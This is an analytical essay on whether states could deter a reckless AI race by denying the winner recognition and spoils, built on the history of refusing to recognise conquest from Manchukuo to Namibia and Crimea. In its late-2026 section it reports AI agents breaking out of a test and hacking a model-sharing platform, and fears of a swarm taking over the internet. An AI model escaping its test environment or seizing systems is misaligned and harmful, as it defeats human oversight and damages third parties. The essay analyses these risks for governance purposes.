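# Can states credibly deny legitimacy and spoils to the reckless winner of an AI race?

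## What the threat is and why it is being considered

An AI race is a competition between states, and the companies based in them, to build the most powerful AI first. In most accounts, the goal is superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some governments and companies expect the winner to gain lasting power over everyone else. Many researchers fear that a rushed developer could lose control of the system it builds, which would affect people in every country, including those that never took part. Other states could respond by announcing in advance that they will refuse a reckless winner recognition, trade and the other benefits of victory. The nearest precedent is the refusal to recognise conquest, which began with the Stimson doctrine of 1932.

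### What the racers are after

The largest supposed prize is military. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) traces the case for an American race to the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational actors that put survival first. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Official rhetoric in Washington is consistent with these assumptions. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that recommendation and President Trump's statement: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

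Companies also speak of a political prize. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, argues that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Winning could also bring money and the scientific and medical advances that superintelligence might produce. The spoils are all these economic, military and political gains. Racers act on their own estimates of the spoils, which may turn out smaller than they hope. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to erode any lead.

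The winner would keep most of the spoils, but everyone would bear the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this asymmetry with two states that each either race or pause. They assume that losing control of a superintelligence would harm the developer and its rival alike, and that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so if either government counts only its own citizens, it ignores most of the harm it risks.

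A 15% chance of ruin looks like a terrible bet even for a state that cares about nobody else, so selfishness can't fully explain why a state would take it. Fear of the rival explains much of the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the term "suicide region" for a situation in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

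Some people also believe that racing is the careful course. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down later and use part of that lead to work on safety. A government that reasons this way will not consider itself reckless, which is a good reason to define "reckless" before anyone wins.

Researchers dispute whether the United States and China are racing. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and not worth running. Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public statements or conduct that suggests it is rushing to build superintelligence. They add that the United States has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a government that wants to win above all else. They also warn that China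 might start racing if the talk of a race takes hold. If they are right that China is not racing now, a threat of denial would mainly be directed at the United States and its companies, which are probably the hardest for other countries to punish.

### The four parts of the threat

A threat of denial is an advance commitment by states to refuse a reckless winner legitimacy and spoils. It needs four things:

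1. a safety standard, which states publish before anyone has won;
2. a finding that a racer breached the standard, which serves as the trigger for everything that follows;
3. a refusal of legitimacy and spoils to that racer if it wins;
4. an expectation of the refusal, strong enough to change what racers do while they can still choose.

In this scheme, a racer is reckless if it pursues superintelligence in breach of the standard and so exposes others to a serious risk they did not accept. Moving fast or winning does not in itself make a racer reckless. Suppose the standard requires outside inspectors to confirm that a developer has control over its current model before the developer trains a stronger one. A state that skips the inspection is reckless even if no accident follows, but an accident does not make a state reckless if it passed every inspection.

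Legitimacy is acceptance by other states that the winner's new position, and the acts based on it, are rightful. States can deny the winner legitimacy without denying it the spoils, or the reverse. Foreign governments might keep buying a winner's products while rejecting its claim to write the rules for everyone else's AI. Or they might accept its position as rightful but keep it out of their markets to protect their own firms. A coalition would want to withhold both, because part of the value of winning depends on cooperation from customers abroad, treaty partners, and suppliers of chips and machinery.

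A racer's expectation that states will refuse it legitimacy and spoils matters more than the refusal itself, because by the time states refuse, deterrence has failed and the dangerous system exists. The refusal also applies only if the racer's gamble succeeds. A racer that loses control of its AI has no victory to deny, and it suffers the catastrophe along with the rest of the world. So if the threat deters recklessness, it does so by reducing the reward for success, since it adds nothing to the penalty for disaster.

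Some theoretical work supports aiming at the reward. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner over second place makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, because states do not need to see loss of control as quite so harmful before pausing becomes their best choice. The model is an imperfect fit for denial, since in it the advantage shrinks for any winner, whereas a threat of denial would shrink it only for a winner that broke the standard.

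### Bans, sabotage and rewards

Denial differs from prohibiting the technology, which is another proposal for stopping a race. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that states halt dangerous advances in AI capability until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. A halt binds careful and careless developers alike, whereas a threat of denial leaves a careful developer free to win. States must also enforce a halt before the system exists. A threat of denial requires less of them beforehand, but if it fails to persuade a racer, nothing in it physically stops the project.

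Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a deterrent based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks a strategic monopoly on power can expect its rivals to retaliate, and those rivals can prepare cyberattacks that would disable its AI project. One capable state can do this alone, but it risks a war between nuclear powers. Denying the winner legitimacy and spoils damages no machines and carries less risk of war, but it requires many states to act together for years.

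Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also mention negotiated benefit-sharing, as part of a slow and jointly supervised route to superintelligence. This would reward states that hold back with part of the gains. Whoever promises such a reward has to hand over a share to every state that complies, while whoever makes a threat has to carry it out when it fails to deter. The promise and the threat could reinforce each other, since a state that expects a share of a careful winner's gains has more to lose by breaking the standard.

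Denial has received much less attention than these alternatives. Rendall and colleagues survey remedies including moratoria, an international agency, a joint research monopoly and shared work on safety, but they do not consider denying the winner its gains.

### What makes a threat credible

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe its maker will carry out. Suppose six friends rent a house by the sea and agree that anyone who has not paid by Friday stays at home. On Friday, the only friend who has not paid also owns the only car. If the other five keep to the rule, nobody goes. She could work this out on Monday, so she never hurried to pay. The rule would work on a friend without a car. To make it work on her, the five could book a van in advance so that they could go without her. Or they could tell the owner of the house to admit only people who have paid, so that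 the decision would no longer be theirs.

The winner of an AI race would have technology that other states want. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in saying so, but many governments hope for the same thing.) A coalition that shut out a winner with such cures would have to justify this to patients in its own countries, even though the boycott could not undo the reckless act. Each member would also be tempted to make a private deal with the winner and leave the others to keep up the boycott. A racer that foresees this will discount the threat from the start, however solemnly governments announce it.

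Preparing to carry out the threat would change the calculation more than solemn declarations would. States could develop other sources of what the winner sells, or pass laws that automatically exclude the winner once someone finds that it was reckless. Both would require states to spend money or give up freedom of action before anything has gone wrong, which is part of what would make outsiders believe the threat.

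### The setting in late 2026

Penalising recklessness has become more topical because the people who build advanced AI now say publicly that they are going too fast. In July 2026, according to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Amodei called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

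Amodei wants slower progress, not a halt, and proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. That step is the most useful for a threat of denial, because evaluators inside a company could supply the evidence needed to find it in breach.

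Within twenty-four hours the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, but agreeing was easier than slowing down. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay his company's sale. Investors were pressing against a slowdown, and AI stocks fell that week.

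On 29 September, company executives and Trump signed a commitment at the White House that the executives called "morally binding". According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Such a commitment may state a standard, but it leaves nobody outside the companies to find or act on a breach.

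Governments had taken up the subject at the United Nations a week earlier. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists the main events. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council and asked for common model-testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

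The United States and China have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs when Xi visited the White House on 24 September. Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the leaders' positions had moved little by then.

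The November talks in Shenzhen produced an unwritten understanding. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The understanding may still be worth having, but other states cannot hold anyone to a rule whose terms they have never seen, and the rule covers the military use of AI, not how carefully anyone builds it.

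As of early December 2026, no government is known to have publicly committed to denying a reckless winner legitimacy or spoils. The closest thing is a demand from Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Aguirre responded to the UN meetings by asking every country to exclude companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. That would withhold one of the spoils now, while the companies still need foreign customers.

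## How refusing to recognise conquest works

In September 1931 officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-run railway in the Chinese region of Manchuria, staged an explosion on the line near the city of Mukden. They blamed Chinese soldiers and used this as an excuse to seize Mukden's arsenal and several towns. The army had planned the seizure, and the government in Tokyo had little control over the army. China appealed to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, and to the United States.

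In earlier centuries other governments would probably have waited to see who won and then accepted the result. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) gives the example of Silesia, which Prussia annexed and the European powers accepted as Prussian in a treaty of 1748. After the First World War states began to turn against this practice. Members of the League promised to respect each other's territory, and in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 governments renounced war as a way of settling disputes. Japan had accepted both commitments. But states had not agreed how to respond if a great power used force anyway and kept what it took.

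### Stimson's note

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of State, had few options. President Hoover believed that economic sanctions led to war and was preoccupied with the Depression. In November 1931 Hoover suggested announcing that the United States would not recognise any treaty that Japan extracted from China by military pressure. Stimson took up the idea in January, angry that Japanese troops had occupied the city of Chinchow after Japan's diplomats had assured him they would not.

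Stimson sent his note to both China and Japan on 7 January 1932. He refused to accept any situation or treaty that damaged American treaty rights in China, including the "open door", which gave foreign traders equal access. He added that the United States did not intend to recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by means contrary to the 1928 pact. This broader refusal became known as the Stimson doctrine. It applied whether or not American interests suffered, and it depended on how Japan had made its gains, regardless of how it governed them afterwards. A threat to deny legitimacy and spoils to the winner of an AI race would likewise depend on how the winner had won.

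The wording of Stimson's note left the United States a way out. Stanley Hornbeck, who ran the State Department's Far Eastern division and doubted that the note would work, is thought to have changed "will not recognise" to "does not intend to recognise". Hoover and Stimson also disagreed about what the note threatened. In his diary, which O’Mahoney (2018) draws on in *Denying the Spoils of War*, Stimson treated it as a hint of tougher action to come. Hoover wanted it to replace such action, and Stimson once had to talk him out of promising publicly that the United States would never go beyond moral sanctions. Japan attacked Shanghai three weeks after the note.

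This is a poor test of deterrence, though, because Stimson sent the note almost four months after the invasion began. By then Japan had already borne much of the burden of taking Manchuria and mainly had to decide whether to keep it. A threat that states announce before anyone has broken the rule might work better, but the Manchurian case provides no evidence either way.

### The League's inquiry and Manchukuo

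The League moved slowly. On 30 September 1931 its Council merely noted Japan's statement that it had no territorial designs on Manchuria. In December the Council appointed a five-man commission under a British peer, Lord Lytton, to establish who was responsible for the fighting and whether either side had acted in self-defence. While the commission worked, a nominally independent state called Manchukuo appeared in Manchuria, headed by China's last emperor and controlled by Japan. On 11 March 1932 the League's Assembly declared that members must not recognise gains made in breach of the League Covenant or the 1928 pact, making Stimson's policy a collective one.

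Lytton's commission reported in October 1932, more than a year after the invasion. Its members avoided formally naming Japan an aggressor, partly because Japan had treaty rights to keep some troops in the region. But they found that Japanese forces had seized a large area of indisputably Chinese territory, and they advised against recognising the new regime. Czechoslovakia, Ireland and other small states wanted the Assembly to condemn Japan at once, while Britain and Italy preferred to seek a practical settlement. Japan weakened the case for a settlement by taking another town in January 1933 and insisting that any agreement include recognition of Manchukuo.

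On 24 February 1933, the Assembly adopted the commission's findings, with only Japan voting against, and members pledged not to recognise Manchukuo in law or in fact. A month later Japan announced that it was leaving the League. The League had taken seventeen months after the explosion at Mukden to agree on findings, even though the evidence consisted largely of soldiers occupying towns. Inspectors would find it harder to establish what had happened inside an AI company.

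A League committee then worked out what non-recognition meant in practice. Manchukuo could not join international conventions or bodies such as the Universal Postal Union. Members would refuse visas on its passports and keep its currency off their exchange markets. They could replace their consuls in Manchuria, provided the new consuls did nothing to imply recognition. Most of these restrictions were easy to get around. A new franking stamp dealt with the postal problem, and other governments could give travellers alternative identity papers.

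No state imposed economic sanctions on Japan. Britain and the United States were both militarily weak in the Far East and in the middle of an economic crisis. A writer in the *New Republic*, quoted by O'Mahoney, compared Stimson's policy to telling an arsonist that one will ignore the fire and keep sending letters to the old address. Foreign companies that looked into the Manchurian market found that Manchukuo's own protectionism left them little to gain there. Germany signed a trade agreement with Manchukuo in 1936 while insisting that it did not recognise it as a state.

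Recognition later spread along political lines. El Salvador recognised Manchukuo in 1934, Italy and Spain in 1937, and Germany in 1938. By 1943 about 22 governments had recognised it, though Japan or Germany controlled many of them. For most of the 1930s Japan lacked legitimacy in Manchuria, but it kept the spoils until it lost the Second World War in 1945.

### From a policy to a legal duty

Stimson's note bound nobody, and he could have dropped the policy himself. States in the Americas wrote the doctrine into treaties from 1933, but the larger change came after 1945. Under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, members must not threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Its drafters did not specify how third states should treat gains made by force. UN lawyers drafted a duty of non-recognition in 1949, but governments adopted nothing firm for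 another twenty years.

States did so first in the law of treaties, agreeing in the Vienna Convention of 1969 that a treaty is void if one party obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. Delegates argued for days about whether economic and political pressure should count as force, and those who thought it should had to settle for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. This matters for AI because the winner of a race might extract concessions by controlling access to its technology, without threatening to attack anyone. Under the convention, that kind of pressure would not make a treaty void.

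In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration, which includes the rule that states shall not recognise as legal any acquisition of territory by the threat or use of force. In 1974 the Assembly added, in its definition of aggression, that no "special advantage" gained from aggression is lawful either. That term covers more than land, so there is some precedent for refusing other kinds of spoils, but only if they were gained through aggression.

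The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, gave the rule its most general form in its Articles on State Responsibility of 2001. Article 40 covers serious breaches of peremptory norms, the rules of international law from which no state may depart, such as the ban on aggression. A breach is serious if it involves a gross or systematic failure to comply. Under Article 41, other states then have three obligations:

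- to cooperate, by lawful means, to end the breach;
- not to recognise as lawful the situation that the breach created;
- not to give aid or assistance that helps to maintain that situation.

The Articles are not a treaty, but many international lawyers regard the duty not to recognise as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and believe they must. Critics reply that states have applied the duty too unevenly for it to count as customary law, and that it is secure only when the UN Security Council orders it. It is doubtful that reckless AI development would break any existing norm of this rank, so states would probably have to create the duty they wanted to enforce.

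### What the duty requires in practice

The International Court of Justice gave the fullest instructions on refusing recognition in a June 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory since the First World War under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. When South Africa stayed, the Council asked the Court what this meant for other states.

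UN members had to refrain from making new treaties with South Africa where it claimed to act for Namibia, and to stop applying the parts of existing bilateral treaties on Namibia that involved active cooperation between governments. Members could keep their embassies in South Africa, but those embassies could not include Namibia in their jurisdiction, and members had to withdraw any consuls from Namibia. They also had to avoid any economic or other dealings with South Africa concerning Namibia that might entrench its authority there.

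The Court told states to withhold cooperation from South Africa's unlawful rule over Namibia, but did not require them to boycott South Africa itself. A country could keep buying South African gold and still comply with the opinion, as long as it did not deal with Pretoria as the ruler of Namibia. Separating an unlawful gain from the rest of the wrongdoer's affairs is straightforward when the gain is a territory with a border, but it would be much harder for an AI system that the winner had built into everything it sold.

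The Court also made an exception for ordinary people. Non-recognition was supposed to protect Namibians, so it should not deprive them of the benefits of international cooperation. Humanitarian conventions stayed in force, and other states could accept South African registrations of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would hurt only the inhabitants. The same reasoning would support an exception for a reckless winner's medicines, and each exception would leave the winner with more of its spoils.

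In 2004 the Court advised that the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory violated international law, and that all states must refuse to recognise the resulting situation and must not help to maintain it. Unlike its 1971 opinion, this one did not list what states must avoid. The Court gave such a list in July 2024, when it advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory was itself unlawful. The list resembles the one from 1971: no treaties that treat Israel as entitled to act for the territory, no diplomatic arrangements that imply recognition, and no economic dealings that may entrench its presence. The Court added that states must take steps to prevent trade and investment that help to maintain the situation. This extends to private business, which matters for AI because companies own the leading systems and make most of the deals.

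The opinions differ on what triggers the duty. In 1971 the Court relied on the Security Council's binding finding that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal, which had legal consequences for every UN member. In 2004 the Court itself found that Israel had acted illegally, and it based the duty on obligations that Israel owed to all states. Judge Rosalyn Higgins agreed with the result but thought this reasoning unnecessary, since the 1971 opinion had not needed it.

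The disagreement matters because, if the duty not to recognise a conquest needs a Security Council decision, any permanent member can veto that decision to protect its own conquests. Russia did this in 2014, when thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted not to recognise its annexation of Crimea. A hundred states then supported non-recognition in the General Assembly, where there is no veto, but the Assembly's resolution did not bind them as a Council decision would have. The United States and China, the countries most likely to produce the winning AI, both hold vetoes.

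### Upholding the rule

Non-recognition does a conqueror little harm, so it looks too weak to change the conqueror's mind. It also requires little sacrifice from the states that practise it, so it doesn't seem to prove that anyone would fight the next conqueror. O'Mahoney argues that governments use it mainly to communicate with one another.

When a state breaks a rule and nobody imposes costly sanctions, other governments may wonder whether the rule still exists. If they jointly and publicly refuse to accept the result, each learns that the others still hold to the rule, and knows that the others have learned this too. Economists and philosophers call this common knowledge. It does not help the current victim, but it makes a joint response to the next offender easier to organise, because each government has less reason to fear acting alone.

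O'Mahoney also sketches the argument as a signalling game with three types of state. One type does not care about the rule, another would accept losses to enforce it in some circumstances, and a third values the rule but would never accept losses to enforce it. In equilibrium, the indifferent states do nothing and the other two types refuse recognition, because refusing demands little of them. An observer who counts fifty refusals can therefore infer that fifty governments value the rule, but not how many of them would accept losses to enforce it.

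Fifty declarations of non-recognition are useful to a government that wants to preserve a rule. But a competitor in an AI race can't learn from them how many of the fifty states would give up something valuable to punish it for skipping a safety inspection. If O'Mahoney is right, states that copied only the declarations would be copying a part of non-recognition that was never much of a deterrent.

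The debates of the 1930s mostly support him. Romania's delegate, Nicolae Titulesco, told the League that it would be better to fail in Manchuria than to change the law to suit the case. John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, was anxious not to antagonise Japan, but he too argued that the League should state its principles even if it could not make countries follow them. Stimson at first hoped to deter Japan, but after the attack on Shanghai he wrote about the morality of the situation and the legal position it would leave behind.

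This is evidence about why governments refused recognition, but it does not establish that refusing kept the rule alive. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, two years after the League's decision on Manchukuo. The League imposed economic sanctions but failed to stop the conquest, and by the end of 1938 a clear majority of states had recognised Italian rule. O'Mahoney argues that Britain and others had given up on collective security and wanted Italy's help against Germany, so they no longer had a rule to maintain. That may well be true, but it also means that refusing recognition stops working when states want something else more than the rule, which is when a threat of denial would be needed.

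O'Mahoney then compares 21 disputes since the First World War over whether to accept gains made by force. In ten of them, other states did not withhold recognition in the end, and in eight of those ten they had never firmly agreed that the use of force broke the rule. When India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961, for example, many governments saw it as the end of a colony. In most of these ten cases, then, the obstacle was disagreement over whether there had been an offence, which arose before anyone had to consider the cost of sanctions. Governments could argue for much longer about whether the winner of an AI race had been reckless than about a conquest, which at least involves troops crossing a border. Those that wanted to trade with the winner would have good reason to prolong the argument.

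### Whether the duty has any substance

In the International Court of Justice's 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the Dutch judge Pieter Kooijmans voted against the paragraph on non-recognition. He did not see what individual states were supposed to do about an "illegal fact", since refusing to recognise the wall would not remove it. He called the duty "an obligation without real substance". Stefan Talmon, a German international lawyer, used the phrase in the title of a 2006 essay on the duty, adding a question mark.

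Talmon's answer depends on whether the wrongdoer claims a legal status or right. An annexing state claims sovereignty, and a breakaway regime claims to be a state. Other governments can reject these claims, for instance by refusing to sign treaties with the regime or to accept its officials as representatives of a state. Like aggression, torture breaks a peremptory norm, but a torturer gains no legal title from it that others could refuse to recognise. On this view, the duty requires real action of other states in cases like Manchukuo and Namibia, but very little where the offence produces no legal claim.

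Talmon and O'Mahoney are looking for different things. O'Mahoney could accept that a refusal has no practical content and still think it useful, because the public declaration itself reassures other governments. A lawyer advising a foreign ministry needs to know which acts to avoid. Neither account treats non-recognition as an economic punishment. The measures that would hurt the conqueror come from the separate duty not to assist, or from sanctions that states choose to impose.

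The analogy between conquest and an AI race is weakest on what the winner needs from other states. A conqueror wants them to recognise its title to the land by accepting its border posts, its passports and its right to sign contracts for the territory, and it can't get that recognition by force alone. Superintelligence would be useful to its owner without any such acceptance. Other states could refuse legitimacy only where the winner made a claim that depended on them, such as a right to set the rules for AI in other countries. To withhold anything else, they would need ordinary embargoes and export controls.

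### When facts create law

International lawyers express the Stimson doctrine in the maxim *ex injuria jus non oritur*, which means that no legal right arises from a wrong. The maxim for the opposite view is *ex factis jus oritur*, or "law arises from facts". Supporters of this view argue that someone has to police a territory, collect its taxes and answer for damage done from it. If one government has done so for long enough, they say, other states should treat it as the government, however it gained control.

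Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, made this case against Stimson in *Foreign Affairs* in 1932. He imagined that China had been forced to cede control of southern Manchuria and that American merchants, with Washington's support, ignored the Japanese customs officers there, and he asked how long peace would last. He argued that if the United States was unwilling to fight for a fair settlement, it would eventually have to recognise whatever situation developed, because keeping a claim alive without enforcing it leaves an excuse for another war.

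Stimson replied that August, in a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations. He argued that governments had made war illegal in 1928, so it could no longer be a source of rights. He said that one state's disapproval might mean little to an aggressor, but the disapproval of the whole world would have a significance it had never had before. O'Mahoney points out that both men doubted non-recognition would force Japan to do anything. They disagreed about whether a world full of unsettled claims was more dangerous than one in which aggressors could expect other states to recognise their gains.

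Later law adopted Stimson's principle, with some concessions to Lowell. One is the Court's exception for births and marriages, which treats an unlawful administration's records of them as valid. British consuls in Manchuria made another by dealing with the local authorities for years without raising the question of recognition. Such concessions can be reversed, as when Britain withdrew its recognition of Italian rule in Ethiopia in July 1940, after Italy had entered the war on Germany's side.

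Lowell was right that leaving claims unsettled has drawbacks. O'Mahoney's *Can treaties end the war in Ukraine?* describes how it makes the war there hard to end. Ukraine expects continued support for its claim to its recognised borders, so it has a strong incentive not to sign them away. Russia can keep fighting in the hope of a new government in Kyiv, or settle for indefinite and contested control, as Turkey has in Northern Cyprus. Under the practice of 1748, the powers might have settled such a dispute with a treaty that favoured the winner.

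## What the record of conquest since 1945 shows

Conquest is much rarer now than in the eighteenth century, when Prussia took Silesia. If states' refusal to recognize conquests caused the decline, that would be evidence that threatening denial can work, because it would mean states had once deterred a whole class of wrongdoers from seizing a valuable prize. Researchers who have counted conquests agree that large ones have declined sharply, but disagree about small ones and about the cause.

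### Four ways of counting

In *The Internationalists* (2017), the law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 abolished the right of conquest, and that states upheld the change by refusing to recognise what conquerors took. They relied on Correlates of War, an academic project that records wars and changes of territory since 1816. A later edition of its data, *Territorial Change (v6)* (2019), covers transfers involving at least one recognised state and lists the land, who gained it, who lost it and how it changed hands.

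According to a review on the history site Bunk, Hathaway and Shapiro count one conquest every ten months on average between 1816 and 1928, and about one every four years in the past seven decades. The area taken in an average year fell from about 295,000 square kilometres to about 15,000. That is about a twentieth of the area from about a fifth as many conquests, so the average conquest also shrank to roughly a quarter of its former size. A state's chance of suffering a conquest in any given year fell from 1.33% to 0.17%, partly because decolonisation created many new states, which spread the risk more widely.

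*Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, an essay in the journal *Humanity*, objects that Hathaway and Shapiro treat 1816 to 1928 as one period. The essay points out that this hides a change in their own data, where the area conquered per decade levelled off after the 1890s and then began to fall. A pact signed in 1928 can't have started that decline, though it may have sped it up. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, also looks for the origins of restraint among nineteenth-century empires.

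The political scientist Mark Zacher found in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that about 80% of wars over territory moved a border before 1945, compared with about 30% afterwards. He counted forty attempts to take territory by force after the Second World War. Few succeeded, and almost none did after the mid-1970s. He attributes this decline to a norm, or shared expectation, that states should not use force to change the borders between them.

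Zacher's success rate is the most relevant of these figures to a threat of denial, because it measures whether aggressors kept what they fought for. But the rate also falls when an aggressor's army is beaten, and in those cases other governments never have to decide whether to recognise a conquest.

Tanisha Fazal, another political scientist, counts the deaths of whole states, defining death as the loss of control over foreign policy to another state. About fifty states have died violently since 1816, nearly all before 1945. Violent state death virtually ceased after that, according to *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*, an article from 2022. States between two rivals had been especially vulnerable, among them Poland, Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940.

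Fazal (2022) explains in *The Return of Conquest?* that the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq count as violent state deaths, although the United States wanted to change the two countries' regimes and left their borders alone. Under Fazal's definition, Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 does not count, because Ukraine survived it. There could therefore be no state deaths even in a world where powerful countries took pieces of their neighbours every year.

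Failed conquests raise a similar problem. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain retook them ten weeks later. The episode belongs in a count of attempted conquests but not in a count of states that ceased to exist or of lasting transfers of land, because the islands ended up under the same government as before.

### Seizures that stay small

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, counted attempts at conquest in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020). He found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, as was widely believed, but that states still tried to take parts of other states far more often than earlier researchers had realised. His 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, uses a dataset of 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

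The method of conquest changed most. Before 1945 a conqueror often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, while today it more often seizes a small area first and then tries to avoid a war. Altman calls this a fait accompli, which leaves the victim to choose between fighting and giving in. Attackers increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the victim was less likely to fight. They sometimes misjudged whether the victim would fight, and many wars since 1945 began this way.

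Seizures of these small, undefended places have not declined. Altman concludes that states are constrained from aggression likely to cause a war, but much less constrained from changing borders by force. This is a problem for Zacher, because the norm he describes forbids both. A defender of the norm could reply that states take small pieces because they expect others to punish large seizures, so the norm is working where it has support. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that aggressors have accepted the principle. Like Altman's reading, it implies that they have learned how much they can take without serious consequences.

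AI developers could learn the same lesson. Suppose states promise to shut out any developer that trains a model above a certain size without an inspection. A developer might stay just under the limit, split the work between two companies, or skip one inspection and see whether anyone objects. Breaking off trade with a great power would look like an overreaction to any one of these steps, but after twenty of them the developer might have built superintelligence.

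Altman has also studied why states risk war over land of little value. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that neither the land's material value nor ethnic ties can explain most of these seizures. They argue that the people responsible more often want to be seen seizing the land, and that this motive often comes from the career incentives of military officers. The Kwantung Army's officers in Manchuria would fit this account.

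If they are right, a threat can fail to deter the person who makes the decision. An officer who wins promotion for capturing a hilltop has little personal stake in whether foreign governments recognise the new border. Similarly, a reckless victory might make the head of an AI company rich and famous at home even if foreign governments refused to accept it. States would have to threaten something that such people personally want, or persuade their government to restrain them.

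### Why large conquests declined

Fazal credits the norm against conquest, which American presidents did much to establish, beginning with Woodrow Wilson. He called for guarantees of territorial integrity for large and small states alike. Fazal notes that this was easier for Wilson because the United States had already finished its own expansion. Later presidents mostly opposed seizures of territory too.

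Conquerors' behavior is some evidence that the norm against conquest matters. They rarely claim a right of conquest any more. Japan ruled Manchuria through the puppet state of Manchukuo, and Russia staged referendums in the Ukrainian regions it annexed. Governments would hardly go to this trouble if they didn't care what others thought. But such pretexts also help conquerors keep their gains, and an AI racer that feared being denied legitimacy and spoils could produce safety reports with as little substance as those referendums.

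It is hard to separate the effect of the norm against conquest from the effect of American power. The United States promoted the norm, protected dozens of allies and led the war that expelled Iraq from Kuwait. Would-be conquerors who feared Washington would have behaved much like ones who respected the norm. One way to tell the two apart is to see what happens when Washington stops supporting the norm. According to a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, President Trump's threats to use force for territorial claims challenge the norm and could bring a resurgence of conflict. It is too early to know whether other states can maintain it without American help.

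Nuclear weapons probably explain why the great powers have not fought one another directly for territory. They explain much less about the rest of the world, since most states have none. They have not always protected their owners, either. Argentina took the Falklands from a nuclear-armed Britain. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. India drove them back without crossing the line in force. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror by making other states afraid to expel it.

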